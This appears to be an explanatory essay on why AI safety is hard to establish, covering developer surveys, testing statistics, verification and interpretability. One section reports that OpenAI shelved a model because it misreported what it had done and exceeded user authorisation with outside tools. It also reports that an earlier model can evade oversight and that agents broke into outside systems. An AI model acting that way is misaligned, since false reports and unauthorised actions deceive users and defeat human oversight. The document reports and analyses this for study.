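Many builders make products around a model that a company or research group has already trained. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of these developers for about an hour each and surveyed 86 more. They then sorted 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, by the concerns raised in the interviews.

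Thirteen of the 18 interviewees worried that the model would produce harmful, biased or inappropriate output. Eight worried about reliability, especially in fields such as healthcare or where the rest of the software depended heavily on the model. Eight mentioned leaks of private data. Another concern was how customers would use the product, and one interviewee described software being used for medical purposes it wasn't certified for.

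In the survey, 87% agreed that the difficulty of interpreting models was a challenge, and no other challenge got wider agreement. One interviewee explained that black-box models make it harder to trace the cause of unexpected behaviour. But only four of the 18 interviewees had raised the subject themselves. It's easier to agree with a statement on a form than to think of it unprompted, so the 87% probably overstates how much this difficulty troubles these developers from day to day.

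Poor documentation scored slightly higher on average than opacity, 4.26 against 4.17 on a five-point scale. The gap is too small to matter much in a survey of 86 people, but poor documentation is easier to fix, because a supplier could publish what data it trained a model on and which safety tests it ran.

The interviewees responded to their doubts in very different ways. One team was building speech recognition for children in several rural areas and had no reason to assume that a general model would recognise their speech. It worked with local organisations to record a wider range of accents, then trained the model further on the recordings. This is among the best responses to doubt in the study, because the team knew which users the model might fail and could collect the evidence it lacked.

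Other precautions were less thorough. Fourteen of the 18 tested their models for safety in some way, but one did this by choosing some questions at random and checking whether the answers were safe. Some used a second language model to grade the first, which is quick, but the second model also makes errors. Seven used filters to catch bad inputs or outputs. Eight said they relied on the companies that supplied their models to follow safe practices, often because of a company's reputation. Only five described studying the available information about a model's risks before using it, and three described examining the data behind it.

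These counts cover only what people mentioned in an hour-long interview, so someone who studies every model carefully but didn't say so would be missing from the five. Gao and colleagues wrote to 667 users of Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and interviewed 13 of them; the other five participants came from the researchers' own contacts. Developers who care about safety may have been more willing to be interviewed, in which case ordinary practice is worse than this.

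The incident reports give some idea of whether developers doubt the right things. Of the reports, 50.3% involved an unreliable model, such as a self-driving system that ran red lights, 32.4% involved harmful or biased output, and 30.9% involved irresponsible or unintended use, including over-reliance. A report could fall under several headings. Developers in the survey rated unintended use the least important concern, which Gao and colleagues read as a blind spot. It is a mild one at most, because 81% of the developers still called unintended use very or extremely important.

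Gao and colleagues also point out that 15.1% of the incidents involved unreliable models *and* unintended use, which they take as a sign that people widely adopt unreliable systems for purposes nobody intended. The arithmetic gives this less support than it seems to. If the two kinds of failure had nothing to do with each other, they would still coincide by chance in

0.503 × 0.309 ≈ 0.155

of the incidents, or 15.5%. The observed overlap is almost exactly that. The incidents are real and some were serious, but in this collection the unreliable systems were no more likely than the others to be ones that people had misused.

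The database also cannot show how often AI systems fail. It contains reports of failures but no count of the times the same systems worked, and it omits failures that nobody noticed or published. Few reports involve problems with training data, for instance, but the public rarely sees that data. The reports do establish that unreliability, which builders say they worry about, is a common cause of publicly reported harm from AI systems.

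### Who decides that a doubt is serious enough?

One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough." A team can measure how often a model gives a bad answer in its tests, but whether two bad answers in a thousand are too many depends on what the answers are for and what people would do without the model. In the survey, 85% agreed that the lack of suitable measures and benchmarks was a problem.

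Some developers let someone else decide whether to proceed. One interviewee, who worked with sensitive customer data, constantly consulted the legal or compliance team. That team had the authority to refuse, and he said, "if they say no, I just stop". At another company, the rules banned "untrusted" outside software but did not make clear what that meant, so developers sometimes decided for themselves. A third interviewee had no AI safety specialist to ask.

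Documentation can help or hinder this. One developer had to record the choice of model, its robustness and the steps taken against known risks so that the company's auditors could inspect them. Another described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for failures. Developers acknowledge the system's limits in both kinds of document, but a disclaimer leaves the customer to deal with them.

These studies covered worries, practices and obstacles, and were not designed to count the releases that builders had cancelled or delayed. Finding out whether doubt ever stops a release therefore requires looking at individual cases, and the clearest recent one is at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

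### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The decision followed concerns its researchers raised during internal testing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI had meant to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. The model could finish longer tasks without human help than the company's earlier models.

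Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the new model OpenAI shelved was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest about its work and did not always tell users correctly what it had or hadn't done. It also went beyond what users had authorised, continuing without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

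Both faults matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, and they can make a model harder to supervise even if it is better at its work. Developers often start checking an agent's output by reading its own account of the work. If the agent falsely reports that it ran the tests, a developer who believes it will skip them. An agent's actions may also leave no trace in the code it writes, so a developer who reads every line can still miss that it went beyond the task.

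OpenAI could not simply have told GPT-6.1 Astra to be more careful. The model was less prone to what Jain called laziness, or giving up when a task becomes difficult, but she described a trade-off between fixing this and keeping the model within its limits. For example, an agent repairing a program may lack permission to read a file it needs. A lazy agent gives up, while one that has learned only to finish may look for a way round the restriction. Users want an agent that stops and asks, but one that asks about everything hardly acts on its own, so developers have to find a balance between these behaviours. In Gao and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers recognised some trade-off between safety and performance in their own work, and 14% did not.

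Nearly all the public detail about the tests comes from Jain, who works for OpenAI, so the evidence that doubt, rather than something else, caused the decision depends largely on her account. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, written before OpenAI had answered Reuters' questions, relies on what she told the *Journal*. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) relies on her statement to the press. But she was admitting that a new product was in some ways worse than the old one, which companies don't usually volunteer, and she did so a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often launched new models.

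The timing also makes other motives possible. OpenAI's agents had broken into outside computer systems over the summer, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just joined calls for slower development. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been especially embarrassing then, so the company may have applied a higher bar than it would have in a quieter year. Jain called the bar for public release "extremely high" but gave no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell or whether the next one will face the same test.

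OpenAI had also released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, despite having doubts about it. That model began to reach customers in early September, and The Standard reports that OpenAI has warned that it can at times evade human oversight. The outcome may have been different for GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less safe than its predecessor, which gave critics inside the company a comparison to point to. Without agreement on how safe a model must be, it is much easier to argue that a model is less safe than the last one than to argue that it isn't safe enough. A rule based on such comparisons would stop safety from getting worse, but relying on it means assuming that the previous model was acceptable.

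OpenAI probably lost less by waiting than most companies would. Customers still had the earlier model, and OpenAI expected its future models to be more capable than the one it gave up. A small company with a single product, or a carmaker that has already installed the sensors in its cars, would lose more by holding back. The *Journal* called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

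The decision also applied only to public release. Many of that summer's known security incidents involved models that OpenAI used internally and never meant to sell, so keeping them from customers would not have prevented those incidents. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well. A week before the announcement, the company had said it was pausing training on its most capable models after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions. That pause was a response to a failure, whereas the company acted on GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before any customer had used the model.

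### When builders keep their doubts to themselves

The concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra reached people who could act on them because researchers raised them, but a survey suggests that AI workers often keep their doubts to themselves. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% named the fear of an industry blacklist and 40% the fear of losing company shares.

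This is weak evidence that people kept quiet about safety concerns. The survey comes from Movchan Agency, a communications firm, and its question grouped concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy" together. Someone who kept quiet about a sales demonstration that exaggerated the product's speed counts the same as someone who kept quiet about a dangerous fault.

The question also asked whether people had *ever* kept quiet, and such figures climb quickly with time. Suppose an engineer speaks up almost always and lets a concern pass in only one meeting out of a hundred. After 170 meetings, the chance of having done so at least once is

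1 − 0.99¹⁷⁰ ≈ 0.82,

the same as the survey's headline figure. About half of such engineers would have done it more than once, which is close to the 54% that the survey reports. Real people differ from one another, and some workplaces are surely much worse than this. But an industry in which people nearly always speak up could produce these results, and so could one in which fear silences them every week. What matters for a release is how often a serious concern fails to reach whoever makes the decision, and the survey did not measure that.

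The reasons people gave are more believable than the 82%. An employee with unvested shares has a lot to lose by annoying an employer, and few companies build the most advanced models. Better surveys would help. AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger protection of AI employees, has run one with approval from an ethics board at Coventry University. The survey records no IP addresses and lets people leave out their company's name. Anonymity removes one reason to hide the truth, but people with a grievance may still be the most likely to answer, and AIWI has its own cause to promote.

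Builders who speak up have some legal protection, depending on where they work and what they report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the largest models. It forbids them to punish certain employees for telling the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. The biggest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a programmer elsewhere in the company may not be covered.

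The Act also sets a very high threshold for danger. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. An engineer who thinks a medical model misses too many tumours would have to rely on other laws. A broader European Union directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product and transport safety, and the EU's AI Act extends that protection to workers who report breaches of the AI Act itself. American vehicle safety law protects employees of carmakers and their suppliers who report a defect, even if no one has broken a rule.

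Many of the doubts that builders describe don't fit these categories easily. The engineer in Shankar and colleagues' study said that nobody knew how a model would behave until it was live, which is not a report of a defect or a crime. If a company releases a model in that state, an employee who objects may have no violation or single fault to report, only a lack of evidence that the model will work.

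## Why does testing not remove the doubt?

Testing can give engineers good evidence about failures that are common enough to turn up in a test. For rare and deadly failures, the testing needed can exceed what any company could run, even if the system never fails during it. This limit follows from simple probability and applies to all software. Learned systems are even harder to test, because they often violate the assumptions behind that probability calculation.

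### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't change the chances of the next. The system passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, and passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen *n* passes can rule out a failure rate of *p* or worse, with confidence *C*, once a system that bad would have had only a 1 − C chance of passing them all:

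(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate per trial is below *p*, a tester needs n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) trials without a failure, which is about 3/*p* when *p* is small. For a failure rate below one in a thousand, that is about 3,000 trials.

The 95% confidence level means that a system exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in twenty. A system that has passed is not necessarily 95% likely to be good, because that also depends on how likely it was to be good before the test.

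If the system fails once during the test, the tester has to include the chance of exactly one failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1 − C

At 95% confidence this gives n ≈ 4.7/p, so one failure makes the test more than half as long again.

| What the tester wants to show | Needed with no failure | Needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 435 million miles |
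| At most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours |
| Under 1% of cancers missed | about 300 cancers | about 470 cancers |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. The limit of 1.09 was the death rate on American roads in 2013. A fleet of 100 self-driving cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. Accepting 50% confidence would reduce the distance only to about 64 million miles, and a car exactly at the limit would then pass half the time.

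All this would establish only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. If they are really 20% safer, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a tester would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, because smaller differences are harder to detect. The human death rate also changes over time. It had been 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a test lasting decades would probably end with an outdated comparison.

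More frequent events are much easier to test for. Showing that a car's rate of reported injuries is no worse than the human rate takes 3.9 million failure-free miles, and 1.6 million are enough for reported crashes. Testing can therefore provide good evidence of how often a car crashes, but it provides less evidence about deaths, because a car could have few minor collisions and still make a rare mistake at high speed.

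For aircraft, engineers most often quote a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A thousand copies of the system running without a break would need over 340 years to complete the 3 billion hours of testing needed to demonstrate this rate. The requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that it still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

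The number for a cancer-screening tool is smaller, but it counts cancers, not patients. If one patient in 200 has the disease, finding 300 cancers means screening about 60,000 people. The hospital must also follow up the patients the tool cleared to find any cancers the tool missed. Using 300 known cancers from an archive would be far cheaper, but an archive contains only cancers that somebody found, and those may be easier to detect.

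A good tool can easily fail this test. A tool that misses 0.5% of cancers, half the 1% limit, has only about a 22% chance of detecting all 300 cancers in the test. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to miss fewer than about one cancer in 5,800. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a tool is bad, and a company that keeps testing new versions until one passes will sometimes approve a bad one.

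### The original argument

Two papers from 1993 made this argument about ordinary hand-written software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not establish the failure rates required of flight controls. Their target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, was stricter than the one in the table. A system that met it would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

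Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether fixing faults during testing might be quicker. In the experiment they used, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that pattern continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But as the program improves, the remaining faults cause failures less often, so testers have to wait longer to find each one. Finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. They describe data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

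Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction, by asking what a perfect record says about the future. If a program has run for a time *t₀* without failing, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it survives a further time *t* is

t₀ / (t + t₀).

When *t* equals *t₀*, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore gives even odds of another thousand, far fewer than a million or a billion.

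Neither argument shows that the software is unsafe. A flight-control program may be good enough to run for a billion hours, and some probably are, but nobody can demonstrate this beforehand by running the program. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, likewise accepts that testing can put an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but not one low enough for systems such as avionics.

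The limit depends on the system. Equipment that shuts down a reactor, for example, acts only when called upon. If it may fail on at most one demand in 10,000, about 30,000 successful trials would show that it meets that requirement, and a test rig might be able to run that many. Butler and Finelli calculated that even their own target could be tested in about 16 months for a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test. Flight controls, by contrast, receive ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

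Others have turned the argument into a fixed rule, for example that nobody can show a failure probability below one in 10,000 or 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and said they had never claimed this. They had argued that each kind of evidence has a limit, which depends on the system, the budget and the state of knowledge.

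### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

Before testing begins, engineers usually know how the system was designed, who built it and how similar products have performed. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor expresses such knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But no assessor can honestly specify the whole distribution. When tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the details of the prior, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that assuming those details risks dangerously unsound reasoning.

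Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for avoiding this. The assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, which leaves many possible priors. The method then uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the test.

A simple case shows how it works. Suppose the assessor will say only that, with probability *θ*, the failure rate is no higher than some target *ε*, which is better than the limit *p* that they want to demonstrate. The least favourable prior puts all of *θ* exactly at *ε*. It puts the rest just above *p*, where the system is unacceptable but very hard to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* trials without failure, the probability that the rate is within the limit is at least

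θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ].

Suppose an assessor wants 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate per mile is no higher than that of human drivers. An assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that the car's rate was at most a tenth of the human rate needs about 76 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. One who was only 50% sure needs about 300 million, so the prior belief does not reduce the testing needed. One who was already 95% sure needs no test miles.

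Prior evidence can therefore cut the testing a great deal, but only if it is already strong. The 90% itself needs to be justified. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. With no prior knowledge of the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes would justify 90%, provided the ninth product resembles the others. But a carmaker would have to know that each of the eight had met the target, and testing just one of them would take about 2.75 billion miles in this example. Such a record can come only from years of service, and a new kind of system is the least likely to have one.

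A single death would also leave the assessor with no confidence at all under the least favourable prior, because the assessor's statement allows a failure rate of exactly zero and a death rules that out. To get any confidence from the method, the assessor must also state the lowest failure rate they find believable. Earlier versions of the method dealt with equipment such as nuclear protection systems, where the tests had to be free of failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extended it to road tests in which failures occur.

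The method also depends on the quality of the records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that decides whether to let an automated car carry on or intervene. It can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none. In their illustration, 50,000 decisions include two failures of each kind, but many real logs would record only that there were four failures. They found that claims based on such coarse records can be dangerously optimistic, even when assessors try to use them conservatively.

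Better logs can be hard to get. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation, and then decide how to label the event. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that these labels are correct.

### What goes wrong when the system is learned

So far *p* has been a single fixed number. For a learned component it depends on the mix of cases. Imagine a pedestrian detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 on dry roads and one in 100 in snow. If one test case in a thousand involves snow, the overall rate is

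0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011,

or 1.1 misses per 10,000. Now send the same car to a place where a fifth of the cases involve snow. The rate becomes about 21 per 10,000, some nineteen times higher, although nobody has changed the detector. The original test was correct, and a longer one with the same mix would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

Testers who know about the snow can test snow separately and weight the results. They can't do this for conditions that nobody has listed. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe many automated systems as working in an *open context*, an environment too varied for anyone to specify the right behaviour in every set of conditions. Hand-written software has this problem too. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability can vary greatly from one user to another. With hand-written software,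 though, an engineer can sometimes find the conditions that matter by reading the code.

The trials may not be independent either. Suppose a team tests its detector on 30,000 video frames from 100 clips, each showing one pedestrian. If the detector tends to either see or miss a pedestrian for a whole clip, the team has effectively run closer to 100 trials than 30,000. With no failures, 30,000 independent trials would support a claim of about one miss in 10,000, but 100 would support only about three in 100. Salako and Muhammad call the assumption of independence "only approximate, at best" for the monitor in a car, because successive decisions can depend on one another. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) adapt the conservative method to such cases by giving the system a separate chance of failing when it has just failed. This avoids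 assuming independence, but the assessor then needs evidence about that chance too.

Dependence also weakens the popular remedy of installing several systems and letting them outvote one another. If three programs each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together about three times in a million million. Butler and Finelli objected that programs written by separate teams don't fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give the plausible reason that an input that is hard for one version is probably hard for the others. Two detectors trained on similar pictures seem likely to share this problem, since a pedestrian in dark clothes at night is difficult for both.

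Testing is unlikely to reveal that two programs' failures are linked. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the two fail together once in 10 million hours. That is a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent, yet engineers could run the programs for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure.

Each software update also restarts the count of failure-free miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers about 600,000 miles a day. If the company issues a new version every six weeks, the fleet drives about 25 million miles on each version, less than a tenth of the 275 million needed.

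Discarding all earlier evidence after every update is too harsh if the change is small. Salako and Muhammad report that other researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference so that safe driving before an update still counts, as long as the assessor can argue that the update was an improvement. That argument is easier to make for a written program, where an engineer can point to the lines that changed and test what depends on them. Retraining a neural network can change nearly all its weights at once, and the network may then detect scooters better but wheelchairs worse, for no visible reason. Even for written software, Littlewood and Strigini saw no limit to the harm a bad fix could do, and thought that only a long run without failure could give confidence in a fix.

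Cars in service collect miles much faster than test fleets do, and Waymo's crash record comes from carrying passengers. But those miles are driven after the decision to release the system.

### What simulation can add

If driving real miles takes too long, a company can simulate them. Computers can run many virtual cars at once and faster than real time, so the number of trials need no longer be the obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that this was a real change since their first paper. They added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulated environment is accurate and whether the program that marks each result right or wrong can be trusted.

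Suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulator leaves out whatever would cause most of the deaths, for instance because its snow doesn't scatter light as real snow does. Simulated driving alone then can't justify more than 95% confidence that the car is safe, however many miles it covers. To raise that limit, the company has to check the simulator against real driving.

Simulation is more convincing when it starts from something that happened. Salako and Muhammad describe work that used data from automated cars on public roads to reconstruct the paths the cars would have followed in different circumstances, including how other road users might have reacted. Other researchers have replayed simulated drives with a safety monitor switched on to see whether it prevents the accidents. Both methods let researchers study what they could not learn from the original drive. Salako and Muhammad still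 say that such results depend on the model and may not be definitive.

Engineers can also focus simulations on dangerous events. In *importance sampling*, they make rare events more common and correct for it afterwards. For example, they might have other cars cut in a thousand times as often as in real traffic, then count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. This can save a great deal of computing. But the correction requires knowing how often cars cut in on real roads, and the estimate still leaves out any event that nobody put into the simulator.

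Scenario testing in simulators is good at finding faults, and a simulated crash can be worth investigating even if nobody knows how often it would happen in traffic. A low crash rate in the simulator is much harder to interpret. Salako and Muhammad cite an argument that scenario testing still needs a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop and for estimating how much risk remains and how closely the simulation matches reality.

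### What a proof can cover

Formal verification avoids sampling by proving a statement about every input in some set. For a neural network *h* that classifies images, a typical statement concerns one image *x* and all its near neighbours:

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than δ.

If the proof succeeds, no change of that size to that picture can alter the answer. Testing could not establish this, because there are too many possible changes to try.

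Such proofs are hard to compute. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, and a network with 300 of them has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible patterns. Verification programs don't check these one by one, but the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large case. In 2022, Mohseni and colleagues considered complete verification of the operational domain infeasible for images and video. Simple models that take a few sensor readings did not have the same difficulty.

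Faster programs can extend these proofs to larger networks, but the proofs would still be narrow. They don't show that the network's original answer was right, so a team could prove that a detector consistently misses a pedestrian. They cover small changes to pixels, whereas snow changes the whole picture. Each proof also covers only one image. A team that completes proofs for 10,000 test images still needs the same statistics as before to draw conclusions about the images the car's camera will capture next year.

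A proof about the whole car would be more useful. Rueß and Burton give the example of an automatic emergency brake. Engineers define a set of situations they know to be safe, such as those with enough distance to stop, and try to prove that braking from any of them always keeps the car within that set. People know how to write down this claim because it is about distances and speeds. But the car gets those distances from its sensors and its learned detector, so if the detector misses a pedestrian, the proof doesn't cover the car's actual situation.

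Littlewood and Strigini raised the same objection to proofs about written software, because a proof always concerns a formal description of the world rather than the world itself. They also pointed out that proofs can contain mistakes. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false, so it was hard to know how much confidence a proof deserved.

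### How much of the older safety engineering carries over?

Testing could never establish the lowest failure rates, so safety standards for hand-written software have relied heavily on how people build it. They call for detailed requirements, reviews, coding rules and thorough tests of each part. Mohseni and colleagues cite an analysis by Salay and others, which found that about 40% of the automotive methods did not apply to machine-learning models, but more than half did. Learned components therefore don't need an entirely new kind of safety engineering. Tracking versions and analysing hazards, for example, make as much sense for a neural network as for any other part.

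Some testing methods can still be applied to neural networks but no longer serve their purpose. Standards often require tests to exercise every branch of a program, and the aviation standard DO-178C requires tests of all the conditions that contribute to a decision. For a written braking rule, this means the tester must try a case where the car should brake and a case where it shouldn't. A neural network does much the same multiplications for every picture, so a single photograph could run almost all of its code and reveal nothing about how it treats the next one. Researchers have proposed counting how many of the network's units respond during testing, but units can combine in far more ways than any test set covers.

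The standards have changed since that analysis. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers and concluded that outside bodies did not yet have a method for certifying a machine-learning system against specified requirements. Carmakers already had a standard for hazards that arise without any fault in the program, such as when a detector works as trained but not as intended. However, it gave no strict criteria for problems specific to machine learning. By 2026 they also had ISO/PAS 8800, which Salako and Muhammad describe as adapting the existing automotive standards to AI. It gives guidance on how to argue that an AI-based system in a vehicle is safe.

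Following a safety standard's recommended practices does not establish a system's failure rate. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini reported that users of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, could not agree on what failure rate a system had achieved by following its recommended practices. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the same standard highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

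Some people have used this difficulty to defend certification without numerical estimates of risk, arguing that nobody can ask for evidence that doesn't exist. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, because regulators would still be accepting a risk without saying how large it might be. The usual practice has at least had some support for hand-written software, since reviewers can trace each line to a requirement and most programs contain parts that people have used for years. Much of that support is missing for a learned component, so the safety argument has to depend more on testing, which was never sufficient alone.

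## Must a system be understood before it is relied on?

If testing can't show that a learned component is safe enough, engineers could look for further evidence by studying how it works. Some people think nobody should rely on a system in safety-critical work until someone understands it. Others think good results are enough, and those who want understanding disagree about what counts as understanding.

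In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argued that AI systems need to be understood. He wrote that developers do not understand how their own systems work. He said this keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical settings, because "we can't fully set the limits on their behavior" and a few mistakes could do great harm.

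Setting limits on a system is different from measuring its accuracy. In conventional software, an engineer can pass every engine command through a line of code that caps it at a fixed value. The engineer then knows, without trying every input, that no command will exceed the cap. The same cap works around a learned component, but it limits only what the car does with the component's output, not how wrong a pedestrian detector can be about what is in front of the car.

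Amodei's claim is too broad as a description of practice. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that a substantial proportion of the AI-based medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use deep learning or other opaque methods. Amodei was writing about generative AI, which can produce almost any text, whereas a device that reads heart traces chooses from a short list of answers. The device's behaviour is easier to limit, although it can still choose the wrong answer. Amodei also has a commercial interest, and wrote that Anthropic would try to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations. But he was admitting a weakness in his own company's product, which makes that part of his account more believable.

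### Medicine already uses treatments that nobody fully understands

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still use lithium to stabilize mood without a settled explanation of why it works. They have evidence that these drugs help. Some medical ethicists conclude that hospitals should also decide whether to use a diagnostic model based on its validated accuracy, and that rejecting the most accurate model because nobody can explain it will harm patients.

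Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. An engineer's plausible explanation of why a detector works could also be wrong, so it can't replace testing.

Babic and colleagues apply the comparison with drugs to medical AI. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they trust it because the FDA has approved it and other experts have examined it. A doctor could trust a diagnostic model on the same grounds.

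One weakness of the comparison is that a tablet made today contains the same compound as the tablets in the trial, whereas a supplier can retrain a model and sell it under the same name. A company can avoid this by freezing the version it tested, but it can't freeze the inputs. These can change much faster than human bodies do, since a hospital, for example, can replace its scanners in a week.

Drug trials have a similar problem, because patients in an ordinary clinic are often older or sicker than those in the trial. But doctors usually know something about a drug that helps them treat such patients. Even if they don't know why lithium steadies mood, they know that the kidneys remove it from the body, so they can predict without a trial that it will build up in a patient whose kidneys are failing. Users of an opaque model often lack even this kind of partial knowledge.

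In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) raise another objection to the comparison, which is that medicine demands different levels of understanding for different tools. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, for example, because the machines can fail in ways that somebody has to control. Cinà and colleagues also argue that tolerating ignorance about some drugs doesn't make it desirable.

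A defence of a device that compares it to a drug should also show that the device has been tested like one. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that the FDA had cleared most AI devices through a route that requires substantial equivalence to a product already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. They wanted more trials for the riskier devices, so their argument supports asking for better evidence, not simply accepting opaque models.

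A made-up example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a readable model finds 90% of cancers and an opaque one finds 94%. A health service that insists on the readable model misses 40 more cancers for every 1,000 patients who have the disease. Now suppose the opaque model finds only 80% at hospitals with a new type of scanner, while the readable one still finds 90%. The opaque model is worse overall if more than about 29% of patients with cancer go to those hospitals. Whether to prefer it therefore depends on how common such shifts are and how soon anyone would notice them.

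Models are easier to experiment on than drugs. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users vary the inputs and see how the output changes. A radiologist, for example, could run the same scan through a model at ten levels of brightness, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient two different doses on the same morning and compare the results.

### Could engineers use models that people can read?

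Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model need not be opaque to be accurate. When each input has a clear meaning, such as a person's age, she says simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the results of different methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team gained more by using readable models to find mistakes in the data and then correcting them.

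Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors. She compares it with a short list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar error rates.

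A computer found these rules by searching for the list *f* that minimises

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in *f*).

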